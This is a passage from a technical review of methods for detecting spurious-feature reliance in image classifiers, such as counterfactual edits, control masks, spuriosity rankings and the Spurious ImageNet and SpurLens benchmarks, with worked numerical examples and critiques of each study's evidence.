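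Separating the concepts raises the question of whether hair should stay brown when a face is made old. The classifier still classified one woman in the study as young when the generator made her older without grey hair or glasses, but classified her as old when the generator also added either or both. With hair and glasses held fixed, the probability that making her old would change the prediction was therefore 0. When they could change with age, as often as the team's causal model predicted for her, the probability was 0.121.

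Bjøru and colleagues argue that when one concept is edited, the concepts that follow from it should be allowed to change too, because the effect of age with the other listed concepts held fixed depends on which concepts are on the list. If age is the only concept, its effect includes every visible sign of ageing. If the list also contains grey hair, the effect of age no longer includes the change in hair. If every physical sign of ageing is on the list, nothing remains for age to change, and its effect is zero by construction. The total effect, which includes whatever follows from age, is the same in all three cases.

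The counterargument is that this stability hides what an investigator of spurious features wants to know. If every old person had grey hair and wrinkles, a classifier that used only hair and one that used only wrinkles would show the same total effect of age. Holding hair fixed distinguishes the two classifiers and matches the definition of reliance. The total effect instead measures how the classifier would treat this person in old age, and it depends on a causal model that someone has to supply. In this study, a language model chose the direction of the causal arrows, within limits that the researchers set.

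The choice often matters less than it did for that woman. For faces the classifier had called young, making the person old changed the prediction with a probability of 0.972 if hair and glasses could change in response and 0.966 if they stayed fixed. For a second classifier, which judged attractiveness, the effect of adding makeup to young women was 0.410 if the apparent shape of the nose and eyebrows could change in response and 0.353 if it stayed fixed. Reporting both numbers is more informative than reporting one, because the gap measures how much of the effect passes through the other listed features under the assumed model.

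Changing only the hair tests reliance on hair without this ambiguity. This edit switched the prediction from young to old for 58.0% of the men and 18.1% of the women. But separating two concepts doesn't remove the texture that the generator leaves behind. When discussing two example faces, Bjøru and colleagues acknowledge that their generator drew grey hair relatively poorly, probably because its training data had few examples, and that this may have contributed to the result.

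### Flips caused by an adversarial pattern

The changes described so far are accidental, so they may have little effect on the classifier. A counterfactual search, however, looks for the edits that most change the classifier's output. A diffusion model keeps the search close to realistic images, but an image can look realistic and still contain a faint adversarial pattern.

Researchers try to catch adversarial patterns by showing the edited picture to other classifiers. If those classifiers also change their predictions, the edit presumably altered something real. But Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* that some adversarial patterns work on many classifiers, and that the usual quality scores can't distinguish these from a real change.

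The DiDAE paper illustrates this with a classifier for blond hair, trained on faces in which hair colour almost perfectly predicted sex. SCE, a search method that uses the classifier's gradients, scored 96.5% on a measure of whether prediction changes carry over to other classifiers. The paper's own method, DiDAE, scored 58.9%. But in the sample pictures, SCE often changed the prediction by painting mask-like shapes and textures onto the face, while DiDAE changed the hair colour or the sex.

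SCE's pictures stop looking like faces, so a person could reject them even though the score did not reveal the problem. Two older methods, DiME and ACE, changed predictions through faint, low-contrast edits, which are closer to being invisible. The score was a clearer warning sign for these methods, at 19.5% and 25.0%. None of these examples is a convincing photograph that fools several classifiers at once through a pattern nobody can see, but the scores would not rule out such a picture.

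Bender and colleagues prefer to judge a method by whether its edited pictures help repair the classifier. A teacher, either a person or a second classifier trained without the spurious correlation, checks each edit that changed the prediction. If only a spurious feature changed, they add the edited picture to the training set with its original label. They then continue training the classifier and measure its accuracy on real photographs in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the label. Gain is the share of the remaining error that this repair removes. On the blond-hair task, it was 35.5% for DiDAE and 23.4% for SCE, which reverses the order of their transfer scores.

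Bender and colleagues go too far in describing Gain as immune to adversarial patterns on the grounds that a classifier learns nothing from an edit without visible meaning. Training on adversarial pictures with their original labels is adversarial training, which does change the features that a network learns, though not necessarily in a way that would help here. Gain is also measured over a collection of pictures, so it can't establish that any one of them is sound. And it depends on the teacher, as Bender and colleagues note. DiDAE's Gain on this task fell from 32.7% to 20.9% in a single run when people labelled groups of similar edits, instead of a second classifier judging each edit. That drop is about as large as the difference between DiDAE and SCE, and the SCE figure also comes from a single run.

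Their other safeguard is to check each edited picture. DiDAE uses another network, such as CLIP, to represent an image as numbers, changes one component of that representation, and generates a picture from the result. The software then runs the picture through the actual classifier and encodes it again to confirm that the intended component changed. In one test, the team had selected the training photographs so that a jet of water predicted "fireboat". According to a simplified copy of the classifier, changing the water-jet component should have altered the prediction for 444 images. The real classifier changed its answer for 109 of the edited pictures, and the component had changed as intended in 92. Another component, which an automatic labelling tool had named "hertfordshire", had 309 expected changes, of which 4 were confirmed.

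This check removes many false leads, but it confirms only that the component changed and doesn't rule out other changes to the image. For a classifier that separated freight cars from passenger cars, the confirmed edits for railway tracks often rearranged the whole scene instead of adding rails.

### Filling gaps and filtering edits

Chun-Hao Chang and colleagues proposed a direct reply to the problem of masks in 2018. Instead of painting a region $r$ black, they let a generative model fill it with something that fits the rest of the image, written $x_{\setminus r}$. In principle, the classifier's output without the region is then an average over all plausible fillings:

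$$p(c\mid x_{\setminus r}) = \mathbb{E}_{x_r\sim p(x_r\mid x_{\setminus r})}\big[p(c\mid x_{\setminus r},x_r)\big]$$

They reported saliency maps that were more compact and had fewer artefacts than those made with other fillings. A realistic filling should lead to fewer crossword predictions than black squares do. Jain and colleagues mention generative fillings but did not include one in their comparison, so it doesn't show how much of the bias such a filling removes.

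The formula is less reliable for spurious features than for most others, because the generator fills the gap with whatever usually appears there, which may well be the spurious feature itself. Nearly all of COCO's racket photographs contain people, so if an investigator cuts the player out of one, a generator that has learned those photographs well should draw another player. Suppose that removing the person cleanly would lower the classifier's probability of "racket" by 0.40, but the generator redraws a person in three fillings out of four. The average drop would then be only 0.10, and the investigator would see a realistic picture and conclude that the classifier barely used the person. The investigator can avoid this by telling the generator what to draw, such as an empty court, but then the filling is no longer neutral, and the court may itself affect the prediction.

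LANCE, which Viraj Prabhu and colleagues introduced in 2023, specifies the change in words. It writes a caption for a photograph, has a language model alter one part of the caption, and has a diffusion model edit the photograph to match. It then filters the results with the help of CLIP. A common score of this kind compares the direction in which the picture moved with the direction in which the caption moved:

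$$\cos\big(E_I(x')-E_I(x),\ E_T(t')-E_T(t)\big)$$

Here $E_I$ and $E_T$ are CLIP's representations of pictures and texts, $x$ and $x'$ are the pictures before and after the edit, and $t$ and $t'$ are the captions.

A filter like this catches edits that failed to happen or went badly wrong, but it is much less sensitive to the faults described above. If an editor turns a bus into a taxi and also relights the street, the picture has still moved mostly toward "taxi". A correlated feature may even raise the score. If CLIP associates age with grey hair, a face that gains wrinkles and grey hair will fit the word "old" better than one that gains only wrinkles. An adversarial pattern that works on many networks could fool both CLIP and the tested classifier. People can check the remaining pictures for obvious faults, but they can't see such a pattern either.

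### Control edits and what to subtract

Instead of trying to filter out artefacts, an investigator can use a control edit to measure their effect. For a generative editor, the simplest control is a no-op, an instruction to return the image unchanged. The investigator runs the result through the classifier and records how much the output differs from that for the original image.

A no-op edit, which redraws a face with its concepts unchanged, would catch a fault that Bjøru and colleagues describe in their own generator. The generator represented age only as young or old. Even when a young person was supposed to stay young, it redrew the face as a typical young one, so someone close to the boundary came out looking younger. If the classifier had misclassified that person as old, any edit could correct the error, and an investigator who had asked for different hair would attribute the correction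 to the hair. Bjøru and colleagues assumed that this effect was negligible for the faces they explained, but they could have measured it with no-op edits.

However, a no-op probably underestimates the side effects of a real edit. An image editor may copy a picture almost perfectly when the instruction is to preserve it, but change the viewpoint and shadows when replacing a bus. A closer comparison is a real edit to something irrelevant. Goyal and colleagues did this with a meaningless dummy concept, and Penzel and Denzler darkened the background behind a dog. With masks, the equivalent is to cover an irrelevant region of the same size.

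Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a probability of 0.90 for its class. Covering the suspected feature lowers this to 0.55, a drop of 0.35, while covering an irrelevant region of equal size lowers it to 0.70, a drop of 0.20. If the effects of the feature and the mask simply add, the feature accounts for at most $0.35 - 0.20 = 0.15$ of the first drop. Its share could be smaller because the first edit may also have lowered the probability in other ways that the second did not, such as by covering part of the object next to the feature.

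The assumption of adding is easier to judge if the numbers are set out by what each picture contains.

| | No mask | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visible | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Feature absent | unknown | 0.55 |

The unknown entry is the image that defines reliance, in which the feature is gone and nothing else has changed. Subtracting the control is a way of guessing that entry, and the guess depends on the assumptions behind it.

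If the effects add as probabilities, the entry is $0.90 - 0.15 = 0.75$. But a classifier adds up evidence as scores, not probabilities, so it may be more natural to assume that the effects multiply the odds. The odds are 9 to 1 for the original picture, 2.33 to 1 with the control mask and 1.22 to 1 with the feature covered. Losing the feature therefore multiplies the odds by $1.22/2.33 = 0.52$. Applied to the original picture, that gives odds of 4.71 to 1, or a probability of 0.825. With the same measurements, the feature now accounts for a drop of 0.075, half of the first estimate.

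Neither assumption holds if the mask and the feature interact. The classifier might drop to 0.55 whenever the feature is missing, with or without a mask. The unknown entry would then be 0.55, and the feature would account for the whole 0.35 drop. This can happen when the mask and the missing feature disrupt the classifier in the same way, so that the mask has no further effect once the feature is gone. The reverse can happen when the classifier could use something else in the picture in place of the feature, but the mask makes that harder. A clean removal might then leave the probability at 0.90, even though covering the feature lowers it a lot.

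The subtraction also fails if the control is a poor match. A black square on a plain sky may affect a network's prediction less than the same square in the middle of an animal. The control then underestimates the mask's effect, and the subtraction overstates the feature's importance. If the supposedly irrelevant region contained something the classifier used, the control overestimates the mask's effect, and the subtraction understates the feature's importance.

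Using many control regions makes the result depend less on any one of them. Suppose an investigator covers 19 irrelevant regions, and covering the feature causes a larger drop than covering any of them. The chance of this happening by luck is 1 in 20, provided the feature's region is otherwise no different from the rest. The control regions should therefore match the feature's region in position and contrast as well as size. This test can show that the feature's region is unusual without assuming that effects add, but it doesn't measure how large the feature's effect is.

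Giving the same edited pictures to a second classifier can control for the effects of the edit itself. Penzel and Denzler's melanoma test did this with networks trained with and without coloured patches. The blending artefacts were the same for both groups, so the much larger response of the networks trained with patches is hard to attribute to the edit. The comparison still assumes that both kinds of network are equally sensitive to artefacts, and it requires a network known not to rely on the feature. Experimenters can train one if they planted the feature themselves, but usually no such network exists for a hospital's finished classifier and a feature that nobody planted.

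## What can natural images show without any edit?

A large collection of photographs contains otters in water and otters on land. An investigator can run a classifier on both groups and compare the results without adding a grey box or generated textures to any picture. The photographs also resemble the images the classifier will be used on, so users could see any failure found on them. But otters on land may differ from otters in water in other ways, and the comparison doesn't control for those differences.

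The investigator also has to first suspect water and then find the few photographs that lack it. Much of the work on this problem since 2021 has relied on the internal units of a separate, adversarially trained network.

### Labelling the units of a network

The adversarially trained ResNet-50 that Singla and Feizi used has 2,048 units in the layer before the class scores. That is too many to inspect for every class, so they kept the five that contributed most to each one. They measured the importance of unit $j$ for class $i$ as

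$$\mathrm{IV}_{i,j} = \bar r_j(i)\, w_{i,j}$$

where $\bar r_j(i)$ is the unit's average activation over the training photographs that the network assigns to the class, and $w_{i,j}$ is the weight connecting the unit to the class score. A unit with an average activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 adds 1 point to the score on average. It outranks a unit with an activation of 0.5 and a weight of 1.2, which adds 0.6.

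Crowd workers then labelled each unit core or spurious from the five photographs that activated it most. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt", they judged all five units spurious. They found more spurious features among the fourth- and fifth-ranked units than among the higher-ranked ones, so inspecting further units would probably have revealed more.

A label based on five photographs is useful only if the unit responds to the same thing in other photographs. For each spurious unit, Singla and Feizi took the 65 training photographs from the class that most strongly activated the unit and asked workers to compare the top five with the bottom five. For 152 of the 160 units, most workers agreed that the heatmaps highlighted the same thing in both groups.

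Up to this point, the photographs used to test for the feature are unedited. To test other classifiers, however, Singla and Feizi used the heatmaps as masks and added random noise:

$$x' = x + \sigma\,(z\odot m)$$

Here $x$ is the photograph, $z$ is the noise, $m$ is a mask with values between 0 and 1, and $\sigma$ sets the strength. Applying the noise is an edit. They preferred noise to black patches because it leaves the content recognisable, but noise can cause artefacts too.

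The clearest case was "drake", the male duck. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 95.4% of the photographs correctly. Adding noise to any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while adding noise to any of the core regions, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6. The noise alone can't easily explain this difference, and Singla and Feizi found similar patterns when the total amount of noise in the two kinds of region was comparable.

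The overall result is harder to interpret. Across four classifiers, all designs from 2019 or earlier, adding noise to spurious regions reduced accuracy about as much as adding it to core regions. Singla and Feizi conclude that the classifiers do not distinguish between the two. But the drops would also be about equal if noise disrupted a classifier wherever it fell. The water also stays visible under mild noise, so the test measures sensitivity to noise on the water rather than the effect of removing the water.

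In *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022), Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, including Singla and Feizi, later replaced the noise test with a method that uses only unedited photographs. They found that the noise test's results depended too much on the strength of the noise. They also point out that some newer classifiers are trained on noisy images, which makes comparisons between classifiers unfair.

### Ranking the photographs in a class

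Wang and colleagues first extended the labelling to all 1,000 ImageNet classes, with five units per class. Workers judged 630 of the 5,000 class-feature pairs spurious, across 357 classes. Some votes were close. For one "Alpine ibex" unit, three workers said it responded to the mountain behind the animal and two said it responded to the animal itself, so it counts as spurious.

The method then scores every photograph $x$ of class $c$ by how strongly it activates the class's spurious units, $\mathcal S(c)$:

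$$\text{spuriosity}_c(x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal S(c)|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal S(c)}\frac{r_i(x)-\mu_{ic}}{\sigma_{ic}}$$

Here $r_i(x)$ is the activation of unit $i$, and $\mu_{ic}$ and $\sigma_{ic}$ are its mean and standard deviation over the class. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation stops a unit with large activations from dominating the average.

Suppose "otter" has two spurious units, one for rippling water with a mean activation of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and one for wet rocks with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.4. An image of an otter swimming past rocks activates them at 3.0 and 1.2, which are 2 and 0.5 standard deviations above their means, so its spuriosity is the average, 1.25. An image of an otter on a lawn, with activations of 1.0 and 0.8, has a spuriosity of −1.25.

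Sorting the class by this score puts the swimming otters at the top and the otters on land at the bottom. The investigator then tests any classifier on the ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring of the class's 50 validation photographs, which the classifier did not train on. Wang and colleagues define the spurious gap as the classifier's accuracy on the top ten minus its accuracy on the bottom ten.

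They did this for 89 classifiers, all from 2023 or earlier. Every one was less accurate on the lowest-ranked photographs than on the highest-ranked ones, typically by 10 to 30 percentage points. CLIP, when given only the class names, did better on the low-ranked photographs than its accuracy on the high-ranked ones would predict, and adversarially trained classifiers did worse than predicted. The gaps varied much more between classes than between classifiers, and different classifiers tended to have large gaps on the same classes (the average correlation was 0.69). Wang and colleagues infer that reliance on spurious features depends more on the training data than on how a classifier learns from it.

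Comparing the two ends of a ranking can also reveal a feature that no heatmap would isolate. Wang and colleagues kept the ImageNet network's units and trained only a new last layer to tell blond hair from brown in a public collection of celebrity faces. Some of the units it used responded to the face rather than the hair. For such a unit, the people in the top-ranked photographs appeared to be of one race and those in the bottom-ranked ones of another. Researchers had already used this collection to study sex as a spurious feature for hair colour, but Wang and colleagues believe they were the first to notice race. Their rankings show that the unit varies with skin colour, but not how much a classifier's answer about hair would change if skin colour alone changed.

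### Large cows, small cows and grass

An accuracy gap can appear even when the classifier ignores the feature. Suppose a classifier recognises 95% of cows that look large in the picture and 65% of cows that look small, whatever is behind them. If large cows happen to make up a greater share of the photographs with grass than of those without, the classifier will be more accurate on the photographs with grass.

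| Background | Share of cows that are large | Accuracy on large cows | Accuracy on small cows | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 90% | 95% | 65% | 92% |
| No grass | 30% | 95% | 65% | 74% |

The overall figures are averages weighted by size:

$$0.9\times 95 + 0.1\times 65 = 92, \qquad 0.3\times 95 + 0.7\times 65 = 74$$

The gap is 18 percentage points, well within the range that Wang and colleagues report, but replacing the grass behind any cow would not change this classifier's accuracy. Size is a confounder, a property that affects accuracy and is also correlated with the feature being tested.

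A confounder can also hide reliance. Suppose now that grass raises accuracy from 85% to 95% on large cows and from 55% to 65% on small cows. If only 30% of the cows on grass are large, compared with 90% of the others, overall accuracy is 74% with grass and 82% without. The gap is −8 points, although grass adds 10 points for cows of either size.

Size has a large effect on real classifiers. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, cut objects out of ImageNet photographs, filled the holes with generated background, and pasted the objects back at different sizes. These were the results for a ResNet-50 with the object in the centre:

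| Share of the picture that the object's rectangle covers | Accuracy on its original background | Accuracy on a random background |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 65.9% | 46.6% |
| One sixteenth | 38.6% | 8.7% |

Shrinking the object on its own background lowered accuracy by 27 points, more than the gap in the cow example. Changing the background lowered it by 19 points for the larger objects and 30 for the smaller ones, so the background's effect seems to depend on object size. These pictures were edited and have visible rectangles around the objects. Some of the drop must come from the editing, because the same network scored 76.1% on ordinary photographs. Fatima and colleagues compared whole classes and found that those with smaller and less central objects were somewhat easier to recognise from the background alone, but the correlation was weak.

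It isn't clear whether such confounders widen or narrow the gaps in Spuriosity Rankings. Wang and colleagues describe one class, "lighter", where the objects are easier to see at the bottom of the ranking. The spurious feature is a flame in the dark, and the low-ranked lighters appear in better light. For that class, the gap probably understates how much classifiers rely on the flame.

Mislabelled photographs cause a more extreme version of the problem. In 15.7% of the classes, classifiers did worse when the spurious feature was present. Accuracy on "car wheel" was 54.2 points lower for the high-ranked photographs, because those showed a whole car and the classifiers called it a car, a reasonable answer that was marked wrong. Among the five classes with the most negative gaps, 80% of the highest-ranked photographs contained objects from more than one class, compared with 8% of the lowest-ranked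 ones.

Confounding also weakens the inference from the correlation of 0.69. All 89 classifiers were tested on the same 20 photographs of each class. If several of the ten lowest-ranked otters are distant or half hidden, every classifier will tend to do badly on them, and the classifiers will have similar gaps whether or not any of them uses water. Averaging over classifiers doesn't remove this effect, because the photographs are the same for all of them. If accuracy is 80% on both the ten lowest-ranked and the ten highest-ranked photographs, the gap for one class and one classifier has a standard error of about 18 percentage points.

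The evidence from retraining is also ambiguous. Wang and colleagues retrained the last layer of five classifiers on the 100 lowest-ranked training photographs of each class. The average gap shrank to under 5 points, and overall accuracy fell by only 1 to 3 points, whereas retraining on random photographs did not close the gap. The classifiers may have learned to rely less on the spurious features, or the low-ranked photographs may have shown smaller objects and made the classifiers better at recognizing small objects.

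The direct remedy is to compare photographs that match on other properties. Comparing large cows only with large cows, and small with small, makes the 18-point gap disappear. But this works only for properties we have measured, and each added property leaves fewer photographs per group. Splitting 50 validation photographs into two categories each for size, lighting and viewing angle leaves about six per group, or three with grass and three without.

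### Photographs with the feature but no object

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) looked for photographs that contain a spurious feature of a class but not the object itself, and checked whether classifiers predicted the class anyway. In a photograph of a bird feeder with no hummingbird, for example, the bird's size or brightness can't affect the prediction.

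To find the features, they also used an adversarially trained network, but they ranked combinations of units instead of single units. For each training photograph of a class, they recorded how much every unit added to the class score. Principal component analysis then found the combinations along which these contributions varied most from photograph to photograph. The class score splits exactly into the parts due to each combination:

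$$f_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_l^{(k)}(x) + \text{constant}$$

where $\alpha_l^{(k)}(x)$ is the amount that combination $l$ adds to the score of class $k$, relative to the class average.

Looking at how much a feature's contribution varies across photographs helps to find features that occur in only some of them. The bird feeder is visible in about 15% of the hummingbird photographs. Suppose it adds 4 points to the score in those and nothing in the rest, while the bird's wings add 1 point in every photograph. The feeder's average contribution is only 0.6 points, so a ranking by average puts it below the wings. A ranking by variance puts it above them, because its contribution has a variance of about 2 and theirs has a variance of zero. Ranking single units by average contribution had missed the feeder.

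For each promising combination, the software started from a plain grey picture and changed it to increase $\alpha_l^{(k)}$. If the result showed a feeder without a bird, and the network still classified it as a hummingbird with high confidence, the feature was a strong candidate for being spurious. One researcher took about 13 hours to review ten combinations for each of the 1,000 classes, and a second checked every one marked as spurious. They agreed that 322 features in 233 classes were spurious.

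Neuhaus and colleagues then sorted the nine million photographs in OpenImages, another public collection, by $\alpha_l^{(k)}$. For each of 100 features, they kept 75 photographs in which two people agreed that the feature was present and the object absent. They called the resulting 7,500 photographs Spurious ImageNet.

They score a classifier by comparing the probability it gives the class on these photographs with the probability it gives on ImageNet validation photographs of the object. The score is an AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen photograph of the object gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen photograph without it. If two hummingbirds get 0.9 and 0.6, and two empty feeders get 0.7 and 0.1, the hummingbird has the higher probability in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. A classifier that ignores feeders should score close to 1.

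| Classifier | Training photographs | Accuracy on ImageNet | Average AUC over the 100 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 57.4% | 0.630 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 81.2% | 0.851 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet, about 21,000 classes, then 1,000 | 87.0% | 0.910 |

Training on 21,000 classes probably helps because bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus have their own labels, so they are no longer good evidence for a hummingbird, a flagpole or a koala. Among the classifiers from 2023 and earlier that Neuhaus and colleagues tested, the best with the usual 1,000 labels reached 0.924.

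A classifier can have a high AUC and still make many errors. The spurious feature for "quill" is handwriting, and the ConvNeXt-L trained on 21,000 classes had an AUC of 0.93 on this feature but labelled more than 70% of the photographs of handwriting as quills. It was usually slightly more confident when a quill was present, which is all the AUC measures. For "puck", all 75 photographs without a puck were labelled "puck" in the same analysis. The puck in a hockey photograph is often tiny or out of sight, so Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that the classifier had learned the players and the rink instead.

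### Why this is stronger than an accuracy gap, and where it falls short

In the cow example, the gap came from how easy the cows were to see. Visibility can't explain a prediction when the predicted object isn't in the photograph, so something else in the photograph must have produced the prediction. A classifier with 1,000 possible labels would seldom predict "hummingbird" by chance for photograph after photograph of feeders without hummingbirds.

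It can be less certain what that something is. Many of the OpenImages photographs for "hummingbird" showed red flowers instead of feeders, because the collection has few photographs of feeders and the combination of units responded to both. Neuhaus and colleagues added photographs of feeders from another website.

A classifier trained on the usual 1,000 classes also has to predict one of its labels, and none of them is "bird feeder". With nothing else to recognise, it might predict "hummingbird" on slight evidence, so a wrong prediction on an empty feeder doesn't show that the feeder matters much when a bird is present. Photographs of bees on a feeder avoid this problem because "bee" is one of the labels, and four classifiers still predicted "hummingbird" for them.

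The larger reservation is that a photograph entered Spurious ImageNet only if at least two of four classifiers had already made the error. The collection therefore shows that such errors exist and that other classifiers often make them too, but it can't show what fraction of all feeders would cause one. It may also favour classifiers that differ from those four.

Neuhaus and colleagues gathered ten photographs each of bird feeders, canal-side buildings and American flags, without using a classifier to choose them. The robust ResNet-50 labelled six of the feeders as hummingbirds, eight of the buildings as gondolas and seven of the flags as flagpoles. These 21 errors in 30 photographs are a strong result for these three features in this network, but the three were among the more striking of the 100.

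Another test used the same photographs but edited the classifier instead of the picture. SpuFix removes the positive contributions of known spurious combinations from the class score and leaves negative ones in place. If the score is 9 and two such combinations contribute 4 and −1, the repaired score is 5. SpuFix reduced the errors from 21 to 7. Many of the wrong predictions therefore depended on the combinations that people had labelled as feeder, building or flag. Artefacts in the pictures cannot explain the difference, because the pictures were unchanged.

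### Comparing photographs with and without the object

In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) combine both kinds of comparison and apply them to multimodal language models, which answer written questions about pictures. They ask GPT-4 for up to 32 things that often appear near an object and filter out unsuitable suggestions. An object detector then scores each photograph for each suspected feature. They show the model the photographs with the highest and lowest scores and ask whether the object is there, using three differently worded questions.

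They do this separately for photographs with and without the object. Llama-3.2, a model from 2024, recognised 96% of fire hydrants in street scenes but 83% of those in unusual places such as a warehouse. That gap could have the same cause as the one for cows, since hydrants in warehouses may be smaller or partly hidden. When there was no hydrant, the model reported one about seven times as often in street scenes as in unrelated pictures. Hydrant size can't explain that difference, although distant, unlabelled hydrants could explain a few cases.

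Unlike Spurious ImageNet, this procedure measures how often the model makes the error when the feature is absent, and it doesn't choose photographs because a classifier failed on them. Selection happens later, when Hosseini and colleagues report the suspected feature with the largest gap for each object. This exaggerates the typical effect, but a comparison with random rankings indicated that the gaps were larger than chance would produce.

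On COCO photographs, GPT-4o-mini's average recognition rate fell from 88.0% with the strongest spurious feature to 67.6% without it. On average, it falsely reported absent objects 26 times as often with the feature as without, though this ratio doesn't show how common the errors were. All five models tested, including Qwen-3.5-9B from 2026, had substantial gaps between images with and without the feature, so the problem is not confined to the ImageNet classifiers of earlier studies.

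### Do failures on generated pictures recur on real photographs?

Unedited photographs can also be used to check generated ones. In *Dataset Interfaces*, Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) tested how well a ResNet-50 recognises plates lying in grass. They generated pictures with Stable Diffusion, and then with a version of it that they call ImageNet*. This version uses a new "word" for each class, learned from that class's training photographs, so that its plates would look like ImageNet's.

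| Generated pictures | Accuracy on "plate" |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, plate in the grass | 2% |
| ImageNet*, plate with no special setting | 90% |
| ImageNet*, plate in the grass | 75% |
| ImageNet*, empty plate | 6% |

In the pictures from ImageNet*, which separate the effect of grass from that of missing food, the missing food accounts for most of the failure. Stable Diffusion's result makes grass look extremely harmful because almost all of its plates were empty, while most plates in ImageNet hold food. The ImageNet* finding agrees with the labels from unedited photographs, where Singla and Feizi had identified food as a spurious feature of both "plate" and "ice cream".

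Vendrow and colleagues then photographed real plates with and without food, on a table and in grass. This broke the link between grass and empty plates that had misled the first test. They present the classifier's predictions on these photographs as confirmation that the missing food caused the failure, but they show only individual predictions and don't report accuracy. The photographs therefore support the explanation but don't establish that the classifier fails as often on real empty plates as on generated ones. Augustin and colleagues also found real images that cause several of the errors DiG-IN had first produced with a generator, which shows that these errors can occur on real images but not how often.

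Finding photographs on the web is less reliable than taking them. When Vendrow and colleagues searched for a plate with utensils, nearly all the results showed empty plates. Although the photographs were real, an investigator who used them to test the effect of utensils would have mistaken the effect of missing food for an effect of utensils.

### Rare combinations and features that nobody ranks

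The photographs that best reveal reliance on a spurious feature are often the rarest. Suppose 48 of the 50 validation photographs for "band aid" show fingers, and a classifier is right on 90% of photographs with fingers and 40% of those without. Even if the photographs are ranked perfectly by the presence of fingers, eight of the bottom ten still show them, so accuracy there is $0.8\times 90 + 0.2\times 40 = 80\%$. The measured gap between the top and bottom ten is therefore 10 points instead of 50. ImageNet also has about 1,300 training photographs per class, but the classifier has already learned their labels.

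Searching a larger collection helps only if it contains the combination. Vendrow and colleagues looked for pictures of plates in unusual settings using a search engine and LAION, a collection of billions of captioned images from the web. The results often lacked either the plate or the setting. An image generator can produce such combinations on request, but it may also change other things in the picture.

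If a feature appears in every photograph of a class, the ranking has no low end. If it appears in none, as with a new hospital's label on an X-ray, the ranking can't be used to predict how the classifier will respond to it.

The ranking also has the limits of the network that produces it. For 46 of the 100 classes in Spurious ImageNet, workers labelling single units had earlier found no spurious feature. One reason is that the five units with the highest average contribution are often near duplicates. For "groom", four of the five units responded to mostly the same photographs, and the workers marked three of those four units spurious and one core. Neuhaus and colleagues identified the bride, the ceiling lights and the trees as separate features of that class.

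Hosseini and colleagues avoid the adversarially trained network, but their rankings depend on GPT-4 to suggest features and on the detector to find them. People agreed with the detector on 93% of a sample from COCO and 90% of a sample from ImageNet. The filter is designed to drop features that are hard for a detector to find, such as sunlight, so the method can't test them.

Wang and colleagues defend using a single adversarially trained network by arguing that strong regularities in the data will influence almost any classifier. They add that adversarially trained networks rely on spurious features more than ordinary networks do, so they are more likely to miss core features than spurious ones. This defence is weakest for classifiers trained on other data. CLIP's pattern of large gaps across classes correlated least with the other classifiers' patterns, and a ranking built from an ImageNet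 network may omit the features CLIP relies on most.

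## Do editing methods measure reliance more accurately than ranking methods?

Answering this question requires running both kinds of method on the same classifiers and comparing each with a correct answer obtained independently of both. Penzel and Denzler's comparison with saliency maps lacked an independent answer, because their score came from the same edited images. Four other studies, from 2022 to 2026, also compare the two kinds of method. In two, the correct answer comes from how the researchers built the classifiers, and in a third it comes from masking. The fourth has no correct answer to compare against, so it can only show where the methods disagree.

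### Shuffling objects between captions

Statisticians often measure how much a model relies on one column of a table by shuffling that column. Suppose each row describes a room, and one column records whether a person is in it. Shuffling keeps the number of rooms with a person the same but breaks the column's connection with the rest of each row. If the model's accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.60, the column's permutation importance is the difference, 0.30.

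Nobody can shuffle the people in a set of photographs this way, so Jabbour, Kondas and colleagues (2024), in *DEPICT*, shuffle captions instead. Each caption lists the objects in a photograph, such as "2 person, 1 couch". The software shuffles the entries for one object between captions, and a version of Stable Diffusion trained on such captions draws a new picture from each. The importance of object $j$ is the loss of performance:

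$$I_j = A\big(f(g(c))\big) - A\big(f(g(c^{\,j}))\big)$$

Here $c$ stands for the original captions, $c^{\,j}$ for the captions with object $j$ shuffled, $g$ for the generator, $f$ for the classifier and $A$ for its AUC. The team averages the result over many shuffles and ranks the objects by that average.

Both terms come from generated pictures, so the pictures from unshuffled captions act as a control edit. If the generator leaves a texture on everything, the texture lowers both terms and its effect partly cancels. Jabbour and colleagues add two checks. The classifier should perform about as well on pictures generated from the original captions as on the real photographs. When they shuffle one object, a separate object-detection network should no longer detect that object but should still detect the others.

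The measure depends on both how much the classifier relies on an object and how useful the object is in the test set. Suppose a classifier of cats and dogs relies on a watermark, but in the test set the watermark is equally common on both animals and unrelated to anything else in the captions. Shuffling the watermark produces the same mixture of images, so performance doesn't fall and the measured importance is zero. Detecting a spurious feature this way therefore requires a test set in which the feature still predicts the label.

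### Rankings checked against known weights

The researchers used a concept bottleneck model so that they would know each concept's true importance. This network first estimates whether each listed concept is present, then computes its final score as a weighted sum of those estimates, $\sum_j w_j \hat c_j$. The researchers can read the weights directly, and they used $w_j\sigma_j$ as the true importance of concept $j$, where $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of $\hat c_j$ over the real images.

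This reference requires no edited images, but it suits shuffling methods. Shuffling replaces $\hat c_j$ with the value from another image, $\hat c'_j$, which changes the score by $w_j(\hat c'_j - \hat c_j)$. The root mean square of this change is $\sqrt2\, w_j\sigma_j$, which is proportional to the reference. The reference and shuffling also both rank rare features low. A concept present in half of the images has a standard deviation of 0.50, and one present in 5% has a standard deviation of 0.22, so with equal weights the rarer concept counts less than half as much. A watermark on a few photographs could therefore come near the bottom of a ranking that matches the reference, even if it changes the prediction wherever it appears.

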